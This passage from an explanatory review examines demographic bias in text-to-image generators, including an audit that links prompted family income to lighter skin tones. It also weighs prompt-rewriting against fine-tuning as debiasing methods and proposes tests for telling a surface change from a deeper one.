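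These three versions of Stable Diffusion are now old, but later generators still show related patterns. *Discovering Divergent Representations between Text-to-Image Models* (2025) described a method for comparing two generators and used it to show that a fast version of Stable Diffusion gave glasses to women working in offices but not to men, and that the generator PixArt tended to put old men in traditional, manual or historical jobs. The differences in posture and helpfulness that Weinmann and colleagues and Tang and colleagues measured in more recent systems are further examples.

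### Income and skin tone

An association between wealth and light skin can affect the pictures even when a prompt doesn't mention race. *Colorism in Multimodal AI* (Maurya, Shukla and Panat, 2026) tested this with identity-card portraits of people in 210 occupations. Each prompt said the person came from a high-income or a low-income family, and half the prompts asked for no makeup, a neutral expression and a plain background. Three commercial generators made 2,515 usable portraits, and GPT-5-mini rated skin tone on the Monk scale, from 1 (lightest) to 10 (darkest).

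| Generator | Average tone, high income | Average tone, low income | Gap without photo constraints | Gap with photo constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 2.88 | 4.42 | 1.65 | 1.43 |
| GPT-5 Image mini | 3.52 | 5.13 | 1.69 | 1.52 |
| Grok-2 Image | 4.26 | 5.06 | 0.95 | 0.64 |

Across the three generators, 96% of the people from high-income families had skin in the lighter half of the scale, versus 69% of those from low-income families. Maurya and colleagues checked GPT-5-mini's ratings on real photographs and found they were off by about one step on average. Random errors of that size would not create a consistent gap between the two groups, but GPT-5-mini could itself be biased about wealth and appearance.

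The extra constraints reduced the gap only modestly, and the reduction could be due to chance. They restricted the style of the photograph and didn't mention skin tone or diversity, so they were not a fairness intervention. The audit therefore shows a strong association in current commercial systems, but doesn't test how well prompt-based debiasing would counter it.

The result matters for rewriters because they often add signs of wealth, as DALL-E 3's did for "a successful person". If such details have the same effect as the words "high income", a rewriter that adds them to make a scene more vivid can also lighten people's skin. Naming each person's skin tone might prevent this, but Maurya and colleagues did not test that.

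### Is a change in the pictures enough?

Defenders of prompt-based debiasing can answer that calling it superficial is no criticism, because its whole aim is to change the pictures, and viewers don't see the model's weights. If schoolchildren looking for pictures of engineers see equal numbers of women and men, it makes no difference to them that the model still associates engineers with men. We don't require human illustrators to be free of stereotypes either, as long as they don't draw them.

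The associations are also sometimes useful. To draw US senators from 1850 accurately, a generator has to associate them with white men. Removing that association to diversify images of today's senators would make the historical images inaccurate. A prompt rewriter can leave the association in place and use different demographic targets for the two periods.

This answers the complaint about weights well, but only partly answers the three claims about pictures. Viewers can see that the women in a balanced set are all white, or that the men hold tools and the women hold cups. The answer also assumes that the rewriter is always running, which nobody can guarantee for an open model that people download. None of these experiments measured what viewers learn from the pictures, so the idea that balanced numbers reduce people's stereotypes is plausible but untested.

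Retraining does not guarantee a deeper change either. In BiasIG, PreciseDebias scored similarly to Shen and colleagues' fine-tuning method, and in the FairCoT experiments, prompt rewriting did at least as well on gender and race as fine-tuning. A retrained model can still be balanced only on prompts like those used to retrain it.

Fine-tuning kept part of its benefit under the prompt search, which couldn't push the fine-tuned model as far towards men as the original, or towards women at all. Fine-tuning also works without a rewriter and doesn't make the prompt longer. However, it requires access to the weights, and changing the target means training again.

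Changing the prompts is enough for a newspaper editor who needs 20 balanced portraits and will look at all of them. A company that calls its generator fair for every user is making a much broader claim, and neither a good score on neutral prompts nor retraining can support it.

### How to tell a surface change from a deeper one

The simplest test is to switch off the rewriter and send the neutral prompt again. Prompt-based debiasing always fails this test. A retrained generator can pass it, but the test prompts must differ from those used in training, and the results should be reported separately for each occupation.

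A harder test would run the same automated search against a fine-tuned model and a prompt rewriter, with the same target and number of attempts for each. Until someone does this, claims that one approach is more robust rest on experiments that aren't comparable. The test should also include two-person scenes and cross-tabulate the results by race and gender, so that a set with white women and Black men but no Black women doesn't count as balanced.

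To find stereotypes in roles and surroundings, researchers could name each group equally often and start each pair of images from the same noise, as Wu and colleagues did. If debiasing has removed these stereotypes, the objects and settings the prompt doesn't specify should no longer depend on gender or race. Researchers could also vary income in the prompt while specifying skin tone, to test whether wealth still changes how people look within each group.

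Measurements inside the model can help locate a change, but they can't replace these tests. When Park and colleagues removed the system prompts, the text embeddings became less gendered but the pictures hardly changed. An intervention could therefore make the text encoder look much fairer while barely changing the images users get.
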